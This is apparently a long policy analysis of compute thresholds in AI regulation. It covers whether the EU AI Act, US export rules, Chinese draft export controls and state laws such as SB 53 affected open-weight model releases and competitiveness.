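Scout: 6 × (1.7 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) ≈ 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP

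Maverick: 6 × (1.7 × 10^10) × (2.2 × 10^13) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Both multimodal models are well below the EU threshold. Meta released the 405B model in Europe and withheld these smaller ones, the opposite of what it would have done if the threshold had driven its decisions. The lighter duties for all general-purpose models don't explain the pattern either, since they apply equally to text and multimodal models. Meta's own explanation, privacy law, fits better, though it is less clear why the exclusion had to cover developers who would never have sent Meta any data.

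Tencent, a Chinese company, excluded the EU from the licence for its open-weight model Hunyuan-Large in November 2024 and gave no reason. The model activates 52 billion parameters per token and was trained on about 7 trillion tokens, which works out to about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. That is below the systemic-risk threshold, so the threshold cannot be the direct cause here either. Tencent may have acted out of fear of European law in general, which included the AI Act.

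### Meta's refusal to sign the code of practice

In July 2025, two weeks before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, Meta announced that it would not sign the EU's voluntary code of practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He predicted that it would "throttle" the development and deployment of advanced models in Europe.

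In Kaplan's statement, Meta came closer than any of the other developers to blaming the rules that a compute threshold triggers, because one of the code's three chapters applies only to models with systemic risk. But Kaplan did not single out that chapter, and he announced no cancelled or delayed release. Refusing to sign the code also did not change Meta's legal duties. The statement shows that Meta disliked the European regime and thought it harmful, but as evidence of harm it is a prediction by a company with an interest in the outcome.

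### From Llama to Muse

Llama 4 Behemoth is the best candidate for a large open release that never happened. Meta previewed it in April 2025 while it was still in training, and Epoch estimated its training compute at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta had not published the weights when the European duties began that August.

The Act is a poor explanation for Meta's decision to withhold Behemoth from the whole world, although the timing may look suspicious. Its two-year grace period for models already on the European market gave Meta a reason to release the model sooner. Meta had also just released the weights of Scout and Maverick elsewhere while excluding Europeans by licence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed Behemoth because engineers were struggling to improve it enough.

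That July Zuckerberg told investors that some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to use, and that Meta wondered whether publishing them would mainly help its competitors. In an essay published the same day, he wrote that more powerful systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta released its next flagship model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 and kept the weights private.

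This decision mattered to users of open models. Epoch scores Muse Spark at about 155 on its index of general capability and Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model of the same month, at 151, though the margins of error overlap. If Meta had released Muse Spark's weights, as it did with Llama 3.1, the world's strongest open-weight model that spring would probably have been American.

American compute triggers are unlikely to have caused Meta to close its best model. By April 2026 Trump had revoked Biden's order, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and the administration's AI Action Plan had encouraged open weights. SB 53 applied, but its duties also cover hosted models, so Meta could not have avoided them by closing the weights. Meta published the most open weights when its legal position in the United States was least certain, and closed its best model after that position had improved. It still published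 the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026.

### Mistral and OpenAI

Mistral loosened its release terms as the EU's duties approached and then took effect. It offered the first Mistral Large, from February 2024, only as a hosted service. Epoch roughly estimates that model's training compute at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. In July 2024, one day after Llama 3.1 came out, Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 2 for research, but commercial use required a paid licence. It released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, four months after the EU's duties began, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification.

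Large 3 may or may not be above the threshold of 10^25 operations. It activates 41 billion parameters on each token, so it would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach that total. Mistral used 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which would take 98 days to reach it at 40 per cent of their rated speed. If the total was lower, the AI Act would have favoured the more open terms, because the Apache licence helped Mistral qualify for the Act's open-source exemption and a research-only licence would not have. The restrictions on Large 2 have a commercial explanation, since Mistral was selling licences for commercial use.

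OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller companion on 5 August 2025, three days after the European duties began. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, and OpenAI too chose the Apache licence. The company reported 2.1 million hours of H100 time for the larger model, which comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed. Epoch estimates 4.9 × 10^24 and labels the figure "Confident", meaning within a factor of three. The model was therefore probably below the EU threshold, but Epoch's estimate does not rule out a total slightly above it.

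In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of gpt-oss for more safety tests, explaining that nobody can take weights back once they are out. The company then fine-tuned gpt-oss to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and released the original weights after concluding that the fine-tuned version stayed below its internal limit for high-risk models. OpenAI delayed the models because open release is irreversible, which worries both regulators and developers, and not because of a legal threshold.

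Altman seems to have released open weights because of competition. He conceded in January 2025 that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open models, days after DeepSeek's open-weight R1 startled the industry. OpenAI still kept the weights of its best models private. GPT-5, released as a hosted model two days after gpt-oss, scores 150 on Epoch's index, while gpt-oss-120b scores under 141.

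### Chinese models up to Kimi K3

The largest open-weight releases came from China, after the European duties began. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). SemiAnalysis dates the model's release to 27 July, six days before the Commission gained the power to fine. With 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, it is the largest open-weight model to date. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reported that Alibaba published the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max in August.

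Parameter totals exaggerate the computation behind these models, which are mixtures of experts. Moonshot AI states on K3's model card that 104 billion parameters are active at a time. The model would therefore cross 10^25 after about 16 trillion tokens:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^13 tokens

K3 would have needed about 16 trillion training tokens to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and 160 trillion to pass 10^26. DeepSeek used nearly 16 trillion for a much smaller model in 2024, so K3 is very probably above the EU threshold. A version of Qwen3.8 whose name indicates 95 billion active parameters would have reached about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP if Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the number it used for Qwen3-8B. These results agree with ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), which cites Epoch for a maximum of roughly 2 × 10^25 among Chinese models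 and reports that none was thought to have crossed 10^26 by 20 October.

Moonshot and Alibaba, two of the world's largest AI developers, published weights for models that were probably above the EU threshold while the duties applied. Their releases show that the threshold did not keep such models from the public. They are weaker evidence about what a Western company's lawyers would have advised, because Moonshot and Alibaba may worry less about an EU fine than Meta or Mistral would.

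Moonshot and Alibaba have strong reasons of their own to publish model weights. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a congressional commission on China, describes a cycle in which free weights and low prices win users, whose improvements attract more users. Developers had made over 100,000 derivative models from Alibaba's Qwen by March 2026. Alibaba has still kept some of its flagship models closed. Epoch lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, and Qwen3.7-Max, from May 2026, as hosted only. Alibaba then opened its next flagship, and no change in the compute rules would explain either decision.

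### How far open models trail closed ones

If the rules had seriously held back open models, the gap between open and closed models should have grown. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The difference was 8 points on its index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated the gap at around three months, so it had widened slightly or not at all, given how imprecise such measurements are.

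The lag is longer in hacking. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, measured four to seven months with an earlier model, down from six to ten months in its previous tests.

These figures rule out a large effect on what is available to download, but not an effect on American and European developers, because the best open models have been Chinese. In late 2025, the newsletter Understanding AI listed open releases that year from OpenAI, IBM, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the Allen Institute and Mistral, and judged none of them as good as the top Chinese models. The four-month figure could be the same even if the rules had discouraged Western releases, provided Chinese models improved quickly enough to make up for it.

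### The 2024 federal report and the "shadow" over open models

The claim that Western developers lost ground because of regulation comes mainly from investors. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, a paper for a16z, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue that official scepticism after the launch of ChatGPT "likely cast a shadow" over open development. They suggest that a developer choosing between two approaches had no reason to pick the one with more legal risk, and they partly blame this for China's lead.

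The mechanism is plausible, but Ramaswamy and Perault offer no survey of developers or example of an abandoned project to show how often it operated. Most of what they blame is not a compute trigger. Their list includes a Senate proposal for licensing AI and statements by Anthropic's chief executive and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. It also includes California's SB 1047, but that bill never became law.

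Ramaswamy and Perault also date the end of the threat to open releases to 30 July 2024, a week after Llama 3.1 came out, when the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, published a report on open weights. Biden's order, which set the first federal compute trigger, had told the department to study the subject. By their account, the NTIA found a wide range of benefits and concentrated on marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add to that of closed models. It recommended that the government monitor open models and not restrict them. The NTIA was more cautious than this summary suggests, since it also declined to say that restrictions would never be justified.

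The next federal trigger was an export rule that the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. It controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations but exempted published weights. Ramaswamy and Perault quote the rule's explanation that their economic and social benefits "currently outweigh the risks". The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. Until then, if the trigger affected developers' decisions about whether to publish weights, it favoured publication.

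If legal doubt had been the main obstacle, American open releases should have recovered after this. Releases at the lower end did recover, as the 2025 list shows, and OpenAI's return to open weights also fits this explanation. But DeepSeek's success explains these releases equally well, and explains OpenAI's better, given what Altman said. Legal doubt doesn't explain what happened at the upper end, where Meta made its flagship model closed when the political climate was friendliest.

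### Cost, chips and danger

Very large open models are scarce in large part for financial reasons. A company that gives away a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train needs another way to recover the expense. Meta could do so from advertising and Nvidia from selling chips. Mistral charged for commercial use of Large 2. OpenAI sells access to its best models, so it had little reason to give away models that would compete with them.

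For Chinese developers, the limiting factor has been hardware. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Moonshot's disclosures point to export-grade Nvidia chips and others from an unnamed supplier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena*. Z.ai says it trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips, the Hindustan Times reported. Scarce chips push developers towards methods that need less computation. Moonshot claims that K3 gets about two and a half times as much out of each operation as its predecessor, K2. The chip shortage explains why open models stayed below 10^26 operations, with no need to invoke AI law.

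Copyright law explains less. Authors have sued Meta and others over the books used in training, but the risk comes from the training itself and applies to hosted models as well. This risk gives developers a reason to keep their training data secret, which many do even when they publish the weights.

Security concerns are a more serious alternative explanation for developers withholding weights, and they will probably become more important. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A developer that sees such results in its own tests has reason to keep the weights private regardless of regulation. Concern about danger also led to the compute triggers, so developers may become more cautious as the rules tighten without either change causing the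 other.

### China's proposed export controls

A rule aimed directly at the transfer of weights appeared on 16 October 2026, when China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model met any one of three tests:

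- It took at least 10^26 operations to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

The commerce ministry cited the danger that criminals or hostile groups would use the technology to attack critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk considers protecting intellectual property an equal motive. It notes that the ministry referred to international practice when explaining its thresholds, and that the operation count matches the one in Biden's order.

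The compute threshold would have little effect by itself, since no Chinese model is known to have reached it. The parameter test would have more effect. ChinaTalk names four Chinese models with over 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3, and expects the next releases from several other developers to exceed that size too. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. A parameter test also covers mixture-of-experts models whose training compute is modest, but it is easier to evade because a developer can build a model slightly under the limit.

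The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would not require K3 to be withdrawn. As ChinaTalk points out, this gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. For later models, the effect depends on the licences. The ministries promised simplified procedures for open-source exports, such as automatic licences. In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Colville says the key question is whether these procedures will be little more than paperwork or a new means of control. Some categories, such as models trained on the most sensitive class of Chinese data, would be banned outright.

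The draft also treats hosted models differently from open-weight ones. Shivam (2026) reported in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreign customers could keep using certain AI services through websites, apps and programming interfaces without a licence. A developer that expected trouble over a licence could therefore keep its weights private and sell access. The European duties and SB 53 apply to hosted and open models alike, so a developer could not avoid them this way.

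The ministries took comments until 15 November but required companies to register exports of the listed technologies from the day of the announcement. The draft cannot explain any release decision before October 2026, but it is the best test so far of whether a legal threshold changes what developers publish, because Chinese companies had been releasing models both above and below the threshold.

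### Releases stopped, terms shaped and projects never begun

The evidence does not support the claim that compute triggers stopped open-weight releases. None of the developers discussed here named a trigger as the reason for cancelling a model, and there are better explanations for the cancellation of Behemoth, the most plausible case. Developers have released at least four open-weight models above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and probably six. This conclusion is firmer for 10^25 than for 10^26, because there have been almost no models above 10^26 to release.

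Law has affected the terms on which models are released. Meta's licences barred European developers from using its multimodal models, and Meta attributed this to privacy law. The evidence that compute triggers in particular had an effect is weak and mixed. The AI Act may have added to a general wariness of Europe, and Tencent's licence could be another sign of that wariness. But the Act may equally have encouraged Mistral to choose a permissive licence. In July 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others warned against "premature restrictions" on open models, but they were arguing mainly about rules that did not yet exist.

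Projects that developers dropped before announcing them are the hardest to assess. Half a dozen models are too few for a statistical study. By comparison, economists led by Rebecca Janßen could follow about four million mobile apps when they measured the effect of the EU's privacy law, and they found that a third of the apps disappeared. Confidential interviews with the people who approve releases would be more informative, particularly at companies that considered publishing a model trained with more than 10^25 operations and decided against it.

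Above the thresholds, this hidden effect is limited because only a few dozen organisations could have paid for the training, and most of them had commercial reasons to keep their models private. Below the thresholds there are far more developers, and some may have been deterred by duties that never applied to them. Critics misread the parameter count in Biden's order as its trigger, and a small company without a lawyer could easily have made the same mistake. Such deterrence would be real, but clearer guidance would reduce it more than a higher threshold would.

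## The 2025 turn to competitiveness in Washington and Brussels

The Biden administration issued a second federal compute trigger a week before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) described it as an attempt to set export and security terms for the world's AI market. The Trump administration announced in May that it would scrap the rule, mainly because it would hold back American companies. By then, politicians in Washington and Brussels were making the same complaint about many other AI laws, most of which had nothing to do with training compute.

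### Licences for closed weights

The rule divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, China and other embargoed countries could buy almost none, and all other countries could buy them up to a cap. From 15 May 2025, a company would also have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more.

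The bureau planned to refuse most of these licences outside the allied group, but largely exempted companies based in the group if they met security conditions. For example, an American developer could have kept its weights in its own secure data centre in Poland, while a Polish company would have needed a licence it was unlikely to get. Customers in Poland could still have used the model over the internet, because the rule put no new limits on hosted access.

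The bureau chose 10^26 partly because it thought a lower threshold would not work, since companies already stored the weights of smaller models around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. Government experts also expected models at 10^26 to make dangerous activities much easier. Biden's 2023 order had used the same number without giving reasons, so this was an improvement, although the first reason concerns what a government can still control and the second was a forecast.

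The rule also covered distillation, which the European Commission's counting method largely leaves out. If a single private model had generated unpublished data used in more than a tenth of a new model's training, the developer had to count the operations that generated the data and those that trained the older model. Suppose a company trains a private model with 8 × 10^25 operations, then uses its outputs for half the training of a second model, which takes 3 × 10^25. The second model would count as at least 1.1 × 10^26 operations and need a licence. If the first model's weights were public, its training would not count, and the second model would probably stay well below the threshold.

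### How the best open model moved the threshold

Published weights needed no licence at any size. American export controls generally do not cover technology that anyone can obtain. The bureau also justified the exemption by arguing that open weights let small research groups study safety and let small companies build products, such as translation software, that leading developers lack the expertise to make. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that the rule did not "in any way inhibit" the publication of open weights.

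Companies that modified an open model and kept the result private were mostly exempt too. They could add up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations under the legal text, although the bureau gave the figure as 2 × 10^25 in its explanation. The allowance could also grow, because its alternative limit was 25 per cent of a figure based on the best open model.

That same figure could raise the threshold for closed models. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. It therefore exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open model on common tests. If matching that open model took 2 × 10^26 operations, a company could export a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 without a licence, and the allowance for modifying open models would double to 5 × 10^25. The National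 Law Review described the scale as free to "float upwards", and better algorithms would not bring it back down.

However, an efficient open model would not have moved the threshold. Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model of 2026, probably took no more than about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. If its methods count as published, a developer could match it with far fewer than 10^26. A closed model trained inefficiently with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would still have needed a licence, even if K3 beat it on every test. This contradicts the bureau's explanation that closed models less powerful than the best open one would be exempt.

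The final rule therefore already addressed the main open-source objection. A developer could have avoided the licence requirement by publishing its weights. Advocates of open models could still worry that the exemption was provisional, since the bureau said it was not imposing controls "today" and would keep monitoring the risks.

### Nvidia, Oracle and the allied governments

The loudest opponents sold chips and cloud computing. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, Oracle executive vice-president Glueck (2024) had already called the plan a worse idea than the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip built to give the government access. A few weeks later, in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025) claimed the rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80 per cent and hand it to China. He cited a newspaper article but showed no calculation. The figure is hard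 to accept because the countries with the lightest restrictions included the United States, Japan, Germany and Britain.

Glueck's practical complaints were stronger. To ship chips worldwide under a single authorisation, a cloud company would have had to meet a security standard written for sensitive American government data, which most commercial data centres have no reason to meet. He thought the allowance for small orders was too low for ordinary cloud services, and he objected that the government had written more than 200 pages without consulting the industry. The bureau invited comments until May, but only after issuing the rule.

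Yet he accepted that the government must control the development of frontier models abroad. He wrote that data centres able to train them use so much power that "you can see them from Mars", and urged officials to find out who controlled these few sites and who their customers were. Defenders of compute triggers make much the same argument.

Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass" that would control technology already found in gaming computers. Its statement does not mention open models or model weights. Nvidia had a large stake in the outcome, since it held over 80 per cent of the market for AI chips, according to Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration* (2025). Breaking Defense (2025) reported that critics feared American exporters would lose the world market to China, as arguably happened with drones after Washington restricted their export.

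Foreign governments objected to being ranked. The countries facing caps on American chips included Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel, and only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the favoured allies. The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* replied that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" and should be able to buy American chips without limits.

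### The rescission

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025), the administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the bureau calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Nvidia, Oracle and the commissioners had already given the same reasons, none of which concerns open weights.

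WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) points out that Trump was visiting the Middle East that week while American companies sought to expand their AI investments abroad. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were in the capped group. The trip may help explain the timing. Support for the rule was also weak by then, although some AI companies had publicly backed it.

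After the announcement, Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded that Commerce had only begun the process of repeal and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The bureau sent a replacement to White House reviewers in February 2026 and withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The control on weights formally ended on 19 November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", according to the text of the rule that ended the control, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so nobody can measure what the trigger would have cost.

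The Diffusion Rule's replacement still regulates by computing power, but it measures hardware rather than training. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they may not buy, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that gives such companies access to more than the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100s. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The administration rejected the Diffusion Rule as excessive, but then adopted a far lower threshold for a narrower group of customers.

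In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend two closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for national security reasons. European Commissioner Henna Virkkunen again answered that Europe was not a security risk, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk' after US AI order* (2026).

### From the Paris speech to the March 2026 framework

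Vice President JD Vance gave the best-known statement of the new policy at an international summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. Like Horowitz, he suspected established companies of asking for safety rules to protect themselves. The speech changed no compute triggers. Trump had revoked Biden's 2023 order three weeks earlier, and the Diffusion Rule stayed in place until the announcement in May.

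Congress came closer to blocking a compute trigger. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models and systems for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband funding, and a compromise that would have shortened it to five years collapsed. On 1 July senators, including Cruz, voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

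No state had a compute trigger in force that day, but New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June, and Senator Wiener added disclosure duties for large developers to California's SB 53 the week after the vote. The moratorium would have made both unenforceable. The margin is poor evidence that senators approved of compute triggers, because the debate was mostly about child safety, musicians' rights over their voices and states' powers.

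The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* three weeks later. It argued that start-ups can use open models without depending on a closed provider, that companies and governments with sensitive data need models they can run themselves, and that American open models could become global standards. It let developers decide whether to publish weights, and proposed better access to computing for academics and start-ups. It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding certain federal funds. The plan changed no compute trigger, but its passages on open models gave developers some assurance about future federal policy.

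Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, went further against the states. It created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. A president cannot cancel a state statute by executive order, so both state triggers survived. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

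In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for national legislation. It recommended that federal law override burdensome state AI laws, that states not regulate AI development, and that they not penalise developers for crimes other people commit with their models. The last recommendation closely resembles what a16z had wanted from California in 2024. The framework has no legal force, but if Congress enacted it, the compute triggers in state laws would be removed.

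### The Draghi report and the request to stop the clock

In his September 2024 report for the European Commission, *The future of European competitiveness*, former European Central Bank head Mario Draghi argued that Europe was falling behind the United States largely because it had missed out on digital technology. He counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology. He cited the AI Act's extra requirements for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power as an example of rules that restrict companies in advance, and noted that some leading models already exceeded that amount.

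In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. That July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked it to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. They wanted to postpone the rules for high-risk uses and the duties for general-purpose models; the model duties were due to start within weeks. The Commission refused, and those duties began on time. Mistral agreed to the code of practice in July despite having joined the request.

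In a speech in September 2025, Draghi said the Act's first rules had taken effect without major complications and that the code of practice had helped clarify developers' responsibilities. He asked for a pause only on the high-risk rules.

The EU's Digital Omnibus, a simplification package that the Commission proposed in November 2025, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for AI used for purposes such as hiring or credit, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. It also added bans on AI-generated child abuse material and intimate images made without consent. It did not change the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations or the duties attached to it, and the Commission's power to fine large developers began on 2 August 2026.

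In 2023, France, Germany and Italy had wanted the EU to regulate applications and leave models to codes of conduct. The Omnibus did nearly the reverse by delaying the rules on applications and keeping the binding rules on models. The Commission's official reason for the delay was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. That reason did not apply to the rules on models, because large developers already had a finished code to follow. The high-risk rules also affect many more European companies, which probably gave politicians more reason to delay them.

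### What compliance costs

The competitiveness argument is that compliance costs money and delays products, so companies move or invest elsewhere and customers turn to foreign models, especially cheap Chinese ones with open weights. Each step is possible, but the best-known cost estimates are mostly about other kinds of regulation.

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sympathetic to the industry, estimated that the AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20 per cent. It drew on a study for the Commission that put the extra cost at up to 17 per cent of the investment in an AI system. Researchers who had worked on that study replied that the 17 per cent applied only to high-risk systems at companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. The Act had no duties for large models at the time, so neither figure measures the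 cost of the compute threshold.

The two forecasts that do concern compute-triggered duties are much smaller. The Commerce Department's covers its 2024 reporting rule, and Verfassungsblog's covers the European safety work. Neither comes from companies' accounts.

The cost of compliance relative to training depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose a developer needs 20 specialists for testing, security and documentation, at $300,000 each, or $6 million a year. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so the team would add about 4 per cent. A run of 10^25 costs about $14 million, so the same team would add more than 40 per cent. The real shares are lower because developers also pay for staff and failed experiments, and many would do some of the compliance work anyway. But a small European company just above 10^25 still has a much stronger case that compliance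 is too expensive than an American one above 10^26.

### Lost time, relocation and Chinese models

Time may matter more than money to a company with a short lead. Open models trailed closed ones by about four months in early 2026, so a developer that spent an extra month on testing could lose a quarter of that lead. The AI Act does not make a provider wait for official approval before release, so the delay is limited to the time the compliance work takes. A licence can take much longer because the company does not control when it is granted.

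The risk of companies relocating is a weak argument against compute triggers. Draghi reported that nearly 30 per cent of the European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 that grew to be worth over $1 billion had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. That is a serious problem for Europe, but the moves he counted predate the AI Act. A model developer that moved would also still be covered unless it gave up its European customers, because the Act applies to any model offered in the EU.

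Chinese open models have gained users, as the 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen show. But these models are cheap and good, and American developers closed their best models for commercial reasons that had little to do with compute triggers. The European duties also apply to Chinese developers, but the Act could give Chinese models an advantage if the Commission enforces those duties only against companies with European offices and revenue to fine. This is a better version of the argument than the general complaint about cost.

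Supporters of compute triggers reply that the rules cover very few companies. This is a good answer to the claim that the rules overload start-ups with paperwork, but a weaker one to concerns about the wider economy, because thousands of businesses depend on those companies' models. If one large developer withheld a model from Europe, none of its European customers could use it. Meta's decision to withhold its multimodal models had this effect, but a compute trigger did not cause that decision.

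### The $600 billion estimate

Supporters of the American moratorium often cited a much larger estimate from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. The CCIA estimated that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue and the rest from savings on government purchases.

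The estimate assumes that differing state rules would slow AI adoption, that preemption would prevent the delay, and that faster adoption would make the economy substantially more productive. The assumed productivity gain is large. Federal taxes take roughly 17 per cent of American output, so if nearly all of the $600 billion came from taxes, output would have to rise by about $3.5 trillion over the decade. Removing state rules alone would have to add about $350 billion a year, or around 1 per cent of the economy.

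The CCIA's number also covers state AI laws of every kind, including those on hiring, chatbots and deepfakes, which affect far more businesses than a threshold of 10^26 operations does. A company that uses AI to answer customers or sort invoices has no duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Those laws could slow its adoption of AI only if they delayed developers' models, made them worse or raised their prices. The CCIA would have to show how large those effects are before attributing any of the $600 billion to compute triggers.

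## State laws that pair compute with company revenue

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois use the same threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations, but apply most of their duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California passed the first of them, SB 53, in September 2025, and the other two states have copied most of its definitions. The revenue test addressed the complaint that compute triggers burden start-ups, but it also led to a dispute over whether a model is any safer because its developer is small.

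### California's two tiers

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the statute, lists their duties. They must publish a short transparency report with each new model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, but need not discuss its dangers. Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. They may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report it.

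Under SB 53, a developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous abilities, how it responds to the results and how it protects unreleased model weights. Its transparency reports must summarise its risk assessments, and it must regularly send the state summaries of any risks it finds from using its models internally. The law sets no standard for how strict a framework must be, but the Attorney General can seek a fine from a large developer that doesn't follow its framework.

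| Subject | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 | Objection it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | More than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Burden on start-ups |
| Main duties | Testing, shutdown capability, yearly audits; no release at unreasonable risk | Published documents and incident reports | Detailed rules in a young field; deterring open release |
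| Misuse by strangers | Reasonable care over safeguards, even in modified copies | No new duty of care | Blaming developers for other people's crimes |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Cost; fines that grow with the training run |
| Fine-tuning | A new developer at 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | Counts towards 10^26; no separate threshold | Confusion over derivative models, in part |

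For a model that cost $140 million in computing, the maximum fine for a first violation falls from $14 million to $1 million. SB 53 does not change existing negligence law, so victims of an attack could still sue. A published framework might help them, because it records which precautions the company thought sensible.

A start-up that uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune someone else's model should have no duties under the Act. The operation count includes the original training run as well as later modifications, so a lightly modified copy of a large model could itself count as a frontier model. But a developer is a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power itself.

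Many of these terms were late changes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes that the bill's author made "to address opposition concerns". He dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. He also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust who is covered and had the Department of Technology advise legislators on the definitions each year.

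Anthropic supported the bill. It told legislators that the bill relied on disclosure, whereas SB 1047 had relied on prescriptive technical mandates, and would formalise what leading companies already did. The University of California also registered its support, although some of its faculty and students had opposed SB 1047. The Chamber of Progress remained opposed. The California Chamber of Commerce, the CCIA and the industry group TechNet wanted further changes, including 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. They complained that a company could be fined $1 million for a paperwork error, though the Act ties the fine to the severity of the violation.

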